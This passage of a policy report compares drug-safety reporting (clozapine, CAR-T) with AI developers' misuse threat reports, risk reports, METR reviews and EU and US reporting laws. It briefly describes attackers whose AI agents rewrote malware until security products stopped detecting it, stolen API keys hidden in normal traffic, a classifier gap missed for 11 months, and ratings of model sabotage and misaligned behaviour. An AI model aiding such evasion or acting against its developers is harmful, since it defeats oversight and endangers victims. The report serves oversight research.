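The FDA refused compulsory training because it would need a system like the fentanyl programme on a much larger scale, which could keep patients from getting pain relief. Its own advisers had voted almost unanimously for compulsory training in 2016. Existing fines were impractical for small violations, and declaring a drug misbranded could cut off patients who needed it. By September 2019, the FDA had not found a violation of either programme. It argued, correctly, that a programme can miss its goals without the manufacturer being at fault, so poor results alone seldom lead to a penalty. In July 2025, the HHS Office of Inspector General still listed all four recommendations as open.

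### Clozapine and the blood test

Clozapine is the only drug approved in the United States for schizophrenia that other drugs have failed to control. It also reduces suicidal behaviour. But in a few patients it causes severe neutropenia, a severe shortage of neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria. An ordinary infection can then be fatal. When the FDA approved clozapine in 1989, it estimated that 1.3% of patients would develop the condition within a year. Of the 112 cases reported worldwide by the end of 1986, 35% had been fatal.

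A blood test can detect the fall in time to stop the drug, so from the start American patients could get clozapine only if they had regular tests. Under the current schedule, these are weekly for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and monthly after that. Manufacturers ran separate systems to enforce this until 2015, when the FDA combined six of them into a single REMS. As in the isotretinoin programme, the pharmacist needed an authorisation before dispensing.

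The FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024), a briefing for its advisers, describes how this worked in practice. The new system had faulty data and long phone waits from the start. In August 2016, the companies estimated that 52% of patients would be refused the drug if the system required a current test result. Many of these patients had probably had the test, but their doctors had not entered the result. The FDA chose not to enforce that rule. When the contractor changed in November 2021, every doctor, pharmacy and patient had to enrol again, and after more disruption the FDA stopped enforcing most of the other rules as well. By 2024, only about 65% of outpatients on clozapine were taking part.

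### What the clozapine reports missed

Doctors who took part filled in a monthly form for each patient, with a box to tick if the patient was having blood tests on schedule. In the last two company reports, the box was ticked for about 96% of patients with a form. Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital, working with the FDA, found less testing in insurance claims. Of the 62,003 times someone started clozapine, only 63% followed a blood test in the previous month. Patients should have about four tests a month in the first six months, but the median was 2.1.

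The FDA's own analysis of claims, through its Sentinel monitoring system, used a stricter measure: whether every gap between blood tests in the first six months was ten days or less. Only 7% to 10% of treatment episodes met it, depending on the period. This figure exaggerates the problem, because one late test in six months counted as a failure and claims can miss tests done in hospital. The claims, unlike the forms, also included patients whose doctors had ignored the programme. These patients were the most likely to be missing tests, and the companies' reports contained no information about them.

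The forms also created false cases. Doctors were supposed to enter a count of 8,000 cells per microlitre as "8000", but many laboratories report it in thousands, and some doctors typed "8", which the system treated as a nearly complete loss of neutrophils. The number of patients with results indicating severe neutropenia rose to 5,467, from between 94 and 241 in earlier reporting periods. Many of these results entered the FDA's national database of adverse events. By August 2024, the companies had corrected or withdrawn 380 reports and could not confirm another 5,766. A regulator's own database is not a useful check on a company's report if both use data from the same faulty form.

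Real cases were hardly more informative. In the last two reports, doctors recorded harm from neutropenia in 319 and 390 patients, but the companies found out what happened to only seven of them.

### Weighing the risk against the burden

Because the FDA could learn so little from the programme's reports, it re-evaluated the risk using health records, insurance claims and published research. In a study with the Department of Veterans Affairs, 0.4% of patients developed severe neutropenia in their first year of treatment, compared with 0.8% in an older American study. The Brigham researchers matched 16,873 patients starting clozapine with the same number starting olanzapine, another antipsychotic. In the first six months, the clozapine patients were hospitalised with a diagnosis of neutropenia about twice as often (5.9 against 2.7 cases per 1,000 patient-years). The FDA concluded that the risk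 was real, was highest in the first months and never fell to zero, but that deaths were very rare.

It was harder to measure how many patients went without clozapine because of the programme. About 148,000 Americans received the drug from outpatient pharmacies in 2023, while between 814,000 and 1.2 million probably have schizophrenia that other drugs do not control. The paperwork is only one reason for the difference. Clozapine also causes heart problems, seizures, severe constipation and weight gain, and many psychiatrists are uncomfortable prescribing it.

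As a rough estimate, if 10,000 people started clozapine, 40 to 80 of them would develop severe neutropenia in the first year at the rates above. In Finnish records that Rubio and colleagues analysed, four of 231 clozapine patients with the condition died within 30 days, which suggests about one death among the 10,000. In a trial by Meltzer and colleagues, patients at high risk of suicide took either clozapine or olanzapine for two years. In the clozapine group, 24% attempted suicide or were hospitalised because they were about to, compared with 32% in the olanzapine group. If 10,000 such patients took olanzapine because clozapine was too much trouble to get, about 800 more would attempt suicide or be hospitalised for this reason over two years.

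This comparison makes the case for removal look stronger than it is. Most of the patients with neutropenia survived partly because a blood test caught it. At the old fatality rate of 35%, 40 to 80 cases would mean 14 to 28 deaths. Whether removal was justified therefore depends on how many patients the programme kept from the drug and how many would skip tests without the programme, and nobody had measured either number. The briefing originally included an estimate that full enforcement could delay or withhold treatment for more than 45,000 patients a year. In a correction, the FDA (2024) replaced that estimate with a count of 64,208 patients who had received clozapine through exceptions to the rules.

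Doctors who used the programme were less hostile to it than its critics were. In a survey by the Brigham researchers, 60% of respondents reported frequent delays because of the required blood tests, but 68% thought the requirement's advantages outweighed its disadvantages. The survey left out doctors who had stopped prescribing clozapine or had never started, the group that a burdensome programme would affect most.

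### The vote and the removal

On 19 November 2024, the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that safe use of clozapine did not require doctors to document test results in the REMS and pharmacies to verify them, and 14 to 1 that it did not require the programme's training. FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024) record the reasons. Most members trusted doctors to continue the tests, as they do for cancer drugs with similar risks. Some expected that a few patients would miss tests, but thought this was better than leaving their schizophrenia untreated. The dissenter on the first question saw a role for a simpler system in the first 18 weeks, when the danger is greatest. The dissenter on the second wanted to keep only the training.

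In February 2025, the FDA announced that it no longer expected anyone to take part in the clozapine programme, and it removed the programme with effect from 13 June 2025 (FDA, 2025). The label still carries the warning and the same schedule of tests, but patients no longer need a database entry to get their tablets.

The decision was probably right. The programme added work without reliably ensuring that patients had their blood tests, and the FDA dared not enforce it for fear of cutting patients off from the drug. But the evidence does not show that a blood-test requirement is useless, because the REMS never operated as designed. The companies' reports documented how badly the programme was working, but they could not show whether it prevented harm. A safety measure can do more harm than it prevents, and a report that covers only the risk would never reveal this, so the reports need to include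 the people who were refused the product or gave up trying to get it.

### The CAR-T therapies

Two weeks later, on 26 June 2025, the FDA (2025) ended the programmes for six CAR-T therapies. In these treatments, a laboratory genetically alters a patient's own immune cells to attack a blood cancer. The cells can set off a dangerous immune reaction or damage the nervous system, so the programmes required hospitals to be certified and to keep tocilizumab, which treats the immune reaction, ready on site.

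The FDA's reasons were similar to those for clozapine. Specialists now had guidelines and long experience treating the reactions, reports of harm had remained stable, and the rules made access harder, especially for rural patients. The agency moved the remaining precautions to the label and relaxed some of them. It advised doctors to monitor patients for at least two weeks, daily for the first week, and advised patients to stay near a hospital and avoid driving for two weeks.

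The certification may have kept reports stable, so their stability does not prove that it was unnecessary. But the risk of removing it is smaller than for clozapine. A few specialised hospitals give CAR-T therapies and watch for reactions that usually appear within days, whereas thousands of doctors prescribe clozapine to patients who must remember their own blood tests for years.

The FDA also kept the research separate from the restriction, so the companies must still follow patients for 15 years to find out whether the altered cells cause new cancers. But the clozapine registry was part of the REMS and ended with it, so the FDA will have to rely on insurance claims, health records and voluntary reports to find out whether patients are still having their blood tests.

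## The misuse reports that AI developers publish now

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish threat reports on misuse that they found and stopped. Most are case studies of hackers, fraudsters and propagandists. They cover individual cases in much more detail than a drug company's periodic report does, but contain very little evidence of how common misuse is or whether the safeguards reduce it. Anthropic also publishes totals of banned accounts and, since February 2026, a recurring report in which it rates the risks of its models.

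The other large developers, including Meta, SpaceXAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot, do not appear to publish a comparable series of misuse reports about their models. Meta's reports on covert influence campaigns cover its social networks, not its models. Several of these companies release model weights, so they cannot see much of what people do with their models.

### Three series of threat reports

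| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | February 2024 | March 2025 | January 2025 |
| Latest report | 8 October 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Time between reports | Three to five months until June 2026, then three to eight weeks | Three to ten months | Over nine months at first, then 10 to 17 weeks |
| Main evidence | Activity on OpenAI accounts; public websites and social media | Activity on Claude accounts; tips from partners; public information | Activity on Gemini; investigations of break-ins; Google's own research |
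| What the numbers mostly describe | Audiences, targets and money | Organisations attacked and records stolen | Few numbers; mostly attackers' methods and malware |
| Action described | Bans, blocked registrations, information for authorities | Bans, stronger safeguards, information for authorities, partners and victims | Disabled accounts, product changes, warnings to software makers |

OpenAI's misuse reports have become shorter and more frequent, and each now covers fewer cases. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) has ten cases, and *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) has seven. Of the later reports, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers a single group of accounts, and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) covers two. The number of cases per report has therefore fallen steeply for reasons unrelated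 to the amount of misuse.

Google comes closest to a fixed schedule. Its February 2026 issue covers the last quarter of 2025, and its announcement of the November issue, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), is filed under the fourth quarter. Anthropic's series is the least regular. On *Threat Intelligence*, the web page of the team that investigates misuse, Anthropic promises "regular reports" but does not say how often they will appear.

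Google's reports also differ in subject. The May issue of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on the work of Mandiant, a Google division that investigates break-ins at other organisations, so it includes attacks that used other companies' models. In one case, criminals had a working exploit for a flaw that let them bypass two-factor authentication in a widely used administration tool. Google is confident that an AI model helped to find the flaw, but does not believe the model was Gemini. An assessor could not treat the issue as a report on Gemini's safety. But Mandiant sees attacks from the victim's side, so it may be able to tell whether an attack succeeded, which a developer's own logs often don't show.

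### How the developers choose cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September report, states that its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical ones. Anthropic hopes the report will help other developers recognise similar patterns on their own platforms and give governments and civil society a clearer view of how threats develop. OpenAI gives a similar reason for publishing, that industry and society will be better able to spot and avoid such threats.

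The choice is sensible for that purpose, because a bank's security team learns much more from the first description of malware that rebuilds itself whenever a security product detects it than from another description of an ordinary romance scam.

Novel cases are a poor basis for claims about trends. Anthropic reports that in most of the operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, and presents this as evidence that AI's role has become more autonomous. That may well be true, but if only 20 of 1,000 cases were autonomous, a report on the 15 most novel could still consist entirely of autonomous attacks. Google found that attackers most commonly use models as ordinary users do, for research and for solving technical problems. Both findings can be right, because one is about a selection of unusual cases and the other is about common practice.

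Evidence about harm is also weak. In February 2026, OpenAI described a scam, probably run from Cambodia, in which a fake dating agency used a chatbot to attract Indonesian men, and its staff then pressed them for larger and larger payments. OpenAI estimated that the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. It relied mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, including daily reports on each victim, and warned that it could not verify their claims. Scammers may exaggerate to impress their supervisors. Drug companies have a similar problem verifying case reports, but the doctors who send them usually have no reason to exaggerate the harm.

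OpenAI rates influence operations on a six-category scale based on how far the material spreads. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the Russian operation in the October report Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. The operators ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them using its models to make campaign material. The scale therefore measures the reach of the whole operation, not how much ChatGPT contributed. It still lets readers compare severity from one report to the next, which is rare in these series.

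Some activity is too ambiguous to classify. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or harmful depending on the context, such as translating a message or changing some code. Unlike drug companies, which report suspected reactions without waiting for proof, AI developers have no common threshold, so one company might count a behaviour as misuse when another would not.

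### The September 2026 report as a drug assessor would read it

Anthropic's September report is a good test because it is so detailed. It covers seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs, in this case to copy Claude without permission.

The first case is a Russian-speaking group whose methods and targets resemble those of Russian state espionage. It attacked more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. Human operators mainly adjusted the instructions. The group also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to send malware to guests it was interested in. It stole more than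 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

Anthropic tries to estimate "uplift", meaning how much more harm the attackers caused with AI than they would have without it, by considering the speed, scale and depth of each operation. Uplift is the right thing to estimate, and estimating it is like asking whether a drug caused a reaction or the patient would have fallen ill anyway. Drug companies can answer that question with trials that have a comparison group, but Anthropic's investigators have to judge what the same attackers would have managed without AI.

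An assessor used to periodic reports on medicines would still find several things missing, starting with a clear reporting period. Anthropic writes in the introduction that it disrupted the operations over the past eight months, but in the cyber section it says six. Both sections date the cases from December 2025 to August 2026, which could be up to nine months. The discrepancy hardly matters in a collection of case studies, but it would matter to anyone comparing the number of attacks with the previous period, which requires a data lock point and a fixed interval.

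The missing exposure figures matter more. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards against harmful cyber tasks, and the report's only case of misuse on them was distillation. The lack of cyber cases may be weak evidence that the safeguards work, because Anthropic put Fable on general sale only in June 2026, when most of the reporting period had passed. If these models handled 5% of all use, the report had 30 cases, and misuse were equally likely on every model, there would be a 21% chance (0.95^30) of finding no cases on them. With usage figures for each model, readers could work out how strong that evidence is.

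The report also omits some signals, because Anthropic selected its cases for novelty. A full list would include refuted signals, which for an AI developer are investigations that found harmless activity, such as a security researcher testing a client's network with permission. Without the refuted signals, an assessor cannot judge whether Anthropic investigates too much or too little.

Anthropic returns to one earlier case. In November 2025, it described how a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out attacks with little human involvement. In the new report, it says that attackers of every kind it investigated now use the same method, and that anyone can download software that reproduces much of it. This is useful follow-up on the method, but not on the group. OpenAI's reports also include actors who came back after a ban. Both companies follow up this way only when something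 noteworthy happens, whereas a drug company keeps an open signal in its table even when there is no news.

The largest gap in these reports is in the evidence that the measures worked. After each cyber case, Anthropic says that it disrupted the activity, strengthened its safeguards and shared information where appropriate. A year earlier, Anthropic (2025) described its measures against misuse as "generally effective". An assessor would ask what share of attempts the measures stop, and how Anthropic knows about the attempts it misses.

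The cases give some indication of how long misuse lasts. Attackers affiliated with the criminal group ShinyHunters stole an Anthropic customer's API key, a code that lets software use a model at the customer's expense, and used it to run further attacks for about three weeks. A French-speaking hacktivist who targeted European political parties worked for a month using only stolen keys, with software that switched between keys and hid the traffic among the owners' normal use. If Anthropic published the dates when each case began, came to its attention and ended, readers could calculate how long misuse usually lasts and whether that time is getting shorter.

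They would also want to know whether the attackers stopped. A ban ends the use of one account, but someone with a supply of stolen keys can switch to another. Even a refusal may not prevent the harm. In early 2026, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting this when it could have recorded the refusal as a success, much as a drug company can report that its guide reached most doctors.

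### Warnings that others can use

Security teams probably get the most from these reports. Alongside its September cases, Anthropic published technical traces such as internet addresses, malware names and Telegram group identifiers. A company can search its own systems for these and may find a break-in it had missed. Drug reports rarely contain anything a reader could act on the same day.

The criminals with the two-factor exploit planned to attack many systems at once. Google found the exploit first and worked with the software's maker to disclose the flaw. Google says this may have prevented the attack, and it is right to be cautious because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

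Investigators also build on one another's work. The security company ESET discovered PromptSpy, Android malware that sends a description of the phone's screen to a Gemini model and receives instructions on where to tap. Google then examined the malware, concluded that its AI component was built for a wider range of tasks than the first public reports had described, and disabled the assets linked to it. Microsoft had described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks in July 2026, two months before Anthropic did. An Anthropic report helped OpenAI connect two of its own cases in 2025.

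Exchanges like these are especially valuable because attackers use several companies' models. For example, a Russian influence operation that OpenAI had banned before used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video generator. Each developer then sees only part of the operation. Drug regulators deal with a similar problem by collecting cases from all companies in one database, but AI developers have no public equivalent.

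The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The exchanges are confidential, which probably makes companies more willing to share details that would help attackers if published. Outsiders can't check how much each member contributes or what the others do with the information, and the agreement does not bind developers outside the Forum.

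The threat reports often come out quickly. Google's February 2026 issue appeared 43 days after the end of the quarter it covers, and Anthropic's September report appeared within weeks of its latest cases. A drug company has 70 days after the data lock point to submit a report covering up to a year. But the delay before publication varies a lot between cases in the same report. A case that Anthropic disrupted in December 2025, for example, could have waited nine months. For urgent warnings, the important measure is how soon the company told the victims, which readers can't verify in most cases.

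These reports also serve as marketing. Google's announcement of its November 2026 report describes autonomous attacks and then promotes Google AI Threat Defense, a security product that uses Gemini. A company that sells protection benefits if readers think the threat is serious, and any developer benefits if readers think it catches criminals well. The findings may still be true. EMA asks drug companies to keep advertising out of their safety materials, and the same rule would suit AI misuse reports.

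### Bans, appeals and referrals

In the transparency hub on its website, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts banned, appeals and bans reversed for each half-year. It also publishes the number of reports of child sexual abuse material that it referred to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. OpenAI publishes figures on its referrals too.

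These figures appear even when nothing remarkable has happened, unlike the case studies. The number of reversed bans gives a rough sign of how often Anthropic locks out innocent users, a kind of harm that the reports on the clozapine programme left out. The sign is rough because many innocent people never appeal and some guilty people do.

The total for bans would be hard to interpret even with exposure figures. It combines everything from spam to attempted cyberattacks, so a large rise could come from one wave of automatically created accounts. The rules behind the bans have also changed, although the headings have stayed broadly the same. In September 2025, Anthropic introduced a new usage policy with more detailed rules on cyber misuse, so bans before and after that date are not quite comparable. When drug companies change how they estimate exposure, they show the results of both methods.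 Anthropic could do the same by estimating how many of the new bans would have happened under the old rules.

In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It summarised each account's activity and compared the summary with a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary of the study, reports that the most common use was making attack tools such as malware, which 67.3% of the accounts (about 560) did.

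This is the nearest any of the three companies has come to the summary tables in a drug report. The catalogue of techniques serves the same purpose as the standard dictionary of medical terms. Anthropic concluded that skill at coordinating AI tools, rather than technical skill, now separates dangerous attackers from the rest. It then updated its classifiers, the automated filters that detect harmful use, to look for the riskiest actors, and extended its monitoring to the warning signs it had found. In drug safety terms, Anthropic evaluated a signal and changed a safety measure as a result. If it repeated the analysis each year with the same categories, it could show whether the change had helped.

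The 67.3% is a share of the accounts Anthropic caught, not of all accounts that misuse Claude. Malware may be easier to recognise than research on a future victim, which can look like ordinary business. Like the fentanyl programme's record of no violations, the figure depends on where the company looked.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes both threat reports and risk reports, and the risk reports are more like a drug company's periodic report. In them, Anthropic rates each kind of risk and argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. It published the first in February 2026 and the second in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes the second as 186 pages long and covering February to July. Like a drug company's report, it covers a defined period, and Anthropic reconsiders the same risks each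 time.

Two of the four ratings worsened in August, though neither rose above "low". The rating for misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developers' or users' intentions) in high-stakes settings went from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised its view of the risk that people would use its models to make known types of chemical or biological weapon, after discovering a classifier gap that had gone unnoticed for 11 months.

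The classifier gap is the best example so far of what periodic review can add to AI misuse reporting. Outsiders would probably not have learned of it from a total of banned accounts or from case studies, which describe attackers the company caught rather than those a broken filter missed. Anthropic disclosed the fault because it was reviewing the whole risk, including its own safeguards. Even so, eleven months is a long time for such a gap, and disclosing it in a six-monthly report is no substitute for finding it sooner.

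In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he was sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. His favourable view depends on the assumption that the company has not left out the worst.

Readers can't easily check the risk reports against Anthropic's other documents, because they cover different periods. The August risk report covers February to July, the September threat report covers December to August, the study of 832 accounts covers March to March, and the transparency hub uses calendar half-years. Readers can't tell how many of the account bans, or of the attacks in the threat report, occurred during the risk report's period. In a drug report, the cases, the exposure and the evaluation all share one data lock point, the cutoff date for the data.

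### METR's reviews

Readers have an outside opinion on parts of the risk reports, because METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports and published its conclusions. These reviews began with a pilot report from the summer of 2025 on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. In it, Anthropic argued that the risk from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material, so it could see what Anthropic was withholding from the public.

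Outside review can lead to changes in a report. METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 dated 11 February, and Anthropic sent METR a revised version on 3 March. METR published its review on 12 March and expected Anthropic to change the public version to match. This resembles the exchange between a drug company and its assessor, except that METR cannot require Anthropic to change anything.

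METR was more critical of the February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR published the original and updated versions of the review, with an appendix on the differences.

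METR published its review of the August report in November 2026 and found that Anthropic had understated how much AI was accelerating its research. The review came about three months after the report, which is close to the 120 days that EMA's safety committee has to adopt a recommendation on a drug report. For half of the six-monthly cycle, readers therefore had only the company's own account.

These reviews show that an AI company can give outsiders confidential material and let them publish an unfavourable verdict. But they depend on the company's consent, and Anthropic decides what METR may see. They have also covered sabotage and automated research rather than misuse, so readers can't learn from them whether the ban totals are complete, whether the threat reports leave out serious cases, or how many people got past the faulty classifier.

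## Recurring reports that AI laws require

METR could review Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic agreed, but the EU and three American states now have laws that require large developers to assess the risks of their models and keep some of their safety documents up to date. Regulators will learn a lot about how developers test their models but little about how people misuse them, because the documents don't have to include a count of misuse. The European Commission can order a developer to improve a safeguard or withdraw a model, while the states can do little except seek fines.

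### The EU Model Report

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly the large-scale harms that only such models make possible. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

A Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025 sets out the details of reporting. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The experts who led the drafting of the part on systemic risk say they wrote it for only about five to 15 companies. Their statement is in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of that part.

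A company that signs must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts a new model on the market. In the report, the company:

- describes the model, how people have used it and how they will probably use it
- estimates each systemic risk and shows how much the safeguards reduce it
- gives its test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
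- describes every safeguard and its limitations
- provides any available reports from outside evaluators
- explains why it considers the risks acceptable, and under what conditions that argument would no longer hold
- outlines how it intends to develop the model over the next six months

The statement of conditions could be the most useful part because it could set the benchmark for failure that the fentanyl programme lacked. An AI developer might write that its argument about cyberattacks depends on a filter that stops at least 95% of harmful requests in tests. If the filter stopped only 80% in a later test, the developer would have to update the report, and the AI Office could hold it to the 95% it had set. But the Code does not require numerical conditions, and vague ones would be much harder to enforce.

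The random samples also help, because they prevent the company from showing only its best results. However, they come from tests, so they contain no evidence of what real users did.

Every Model Report must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers; and loss of human control over a model. The first three mostly involve misuse. The company must also look for other systemic risks, but a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market. A romance scam run with a chatbot would probably not qualify, although such scams appear regularly in the developers' threat reports.

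For each risk, the company has to write scenarios of how the harm could happen. This requirement is similar to the heading on illegal misuse in a drug's risk management plan, and it would be new work for many developers. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

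### The six-month rule and its exceptions

A company must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined its argument that the risks are acceptable. Such grounds include a serious incident, a near miss, or a major change in how people use the model. If the company changes the model in a way that requires an update, such as by giving it new tools, it must finish updating the report before it releases the change. These rules resemble those for updating a risk management plan and have the same weakness, which is that they depend on someone noticing the change.

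For its most capable models, the company must also send an updated report at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. There are three exceptions. The company can skip the update if:

- the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and other resources have not changed since the last report
- the company will release a more capable model in less than a month
- for every systemic risk, the model is at least about as safe as a reference model, such as one that has already gone through the full assessment

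The exception for unchanged models would make no sense for medicines, because companies have to keep reporting on a drug even though its active substance never changes. People can likewise find new ways to misuse an AI model that has not changed in six months. The general rule would still require the developer to report a major change in use, but only if the developer noticed the change and judged it serious enough. A developer that does not look for new kinds of misuse could therefore skip the report, and would have less reason to start looking.

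The six-month rule may also stop applying to a model while many people still use it. Suppose a company releases a model on 1 January and a much better one on 1 June. It must send a report on the new model by 1 June. But the old model may no longer count as one of the company's most capable, and the update due in July would then not be required. A company that released a better model every five months might never owe a six-monthly update on any model.

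The AI Office could lose track of how misuse of a particular model develops, although it would still receive a new report every five months and the newest models are probably the most dangerous. Drug regulators ask for less frequent reports on old products, but they do not stop requiring them just because the maker has launched a better drug.

The company must give the AI Office each update within five business days of approving it internally, with a log of what has changed and why. The company can deliver a report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version with its main argument and the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The Code has no equivalent of the data lock point, so reports from two companies may cover different periods even if they arrive on the same day.

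### Monitoring after release

Signatories must keep monitoring a model while it is on the market to find out whether a risk has become unacceptable or the Model Report needs an update. The Code lists 11 example methods. Signatories must consider them but don't have to use them all. One is collecting information about breaches of the model's use restrictions and any resulting incidents. Others include analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, opening channels for anonymous reports, and monitoring known malware and public forums for signs of how people use the model.

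The Code comes closest to requiring misuse data in its example about breaches. One developer might count the accounts it bans each month for attempted cyberattacks, while another might rely on user feedback and rewards for people who find flaws. Both could argue that they had taken the list into account, but only the first would know whether misuse was rising.

The Code lists exposure, measured by the number of business users and end users, among possible sources of risk, so companies should consider it when they identify risks. But the Model Report only has to describe how people have used the model, and the Code doesn't require a figure that the AI Office could use to calculate rates.

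Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Models that are similarly safe to a reference model are exempt. This requirement improves on the arrangement between Anthropic and METR, because signatories have to let some outsiders in. The evaluators can check how easily someone could get past the safeguards, but not how often anyone has, because they don't see the logs.

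Each signatory also keeps a framework that describes how it manages systemic risks across all its models. At least every 12 months, it must assess whether the framework is adequate and list any failures to follow it, with the reasons. An honest list would be very useful to a regulator, but the Code expressly requires signatories to send only the framework and its updates, so the AI Office may have to ask for the yearly assessment.

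Serious incidents have a separate and faster channel, with deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm.

### Who signed the Code, and what the Commission can do

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, signed only the safety chapter. DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). Companies that have not signed still have to comply with the Act, but they can show compliance in other ways and don't have to send the AI Office a Model Report in the Code's format.

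The duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, examine a model and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the company withdraw the model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million.

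On paper, these powers are comparable to those of drug regulators, but the procedure is much less developed. The EU has a timetable for periodic drug reports, but the Code sets no deadline for the AI Office to reach a conclusion on a Model Report. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first choice, and may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough. Starting with dialogue is sensible because both sides are new to this, but the fentanyl programme shows how long dialogue can delay a remedy.

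The AI Office also needs enough people to read the reports. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 staff and warned that slow recruitment and European public-sector hiring rules would drive good candidates elsewhere.

The public will see much less than the AI Office. The AI Office receives the whole report, except for anything that national security law requires the company to remove. The company must publish a summary only if one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a precise account of a filter's limitations would help attackers, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the AI Office is asking good questions.

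### California's framework and confidential summaries

California, New York and Illinois have laws that share the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of the recurring duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations (ten times the EU threshold) and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

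Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any modifications within 30 days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. It must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, including the results of risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part (Mayer Brown, 2025). This report covers the model at launch, so the company doesn't have to add what it later learns about how people use the model.

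The laws cover misuse only when the potential harm is catastrophic. The New York version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

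Most cases in the developers' threat reports fall far below this threshold. The theft of 300,000 identity records by a hacker using a model would meet it only if the damage exceeded $1 billion and the model had worked almost alone. Fraud in which a person closely directed the model would not meet it, regardless of the amount stolen.

Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, a large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The company can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The law keeps these summaries confidential and exempts them from public records requests.

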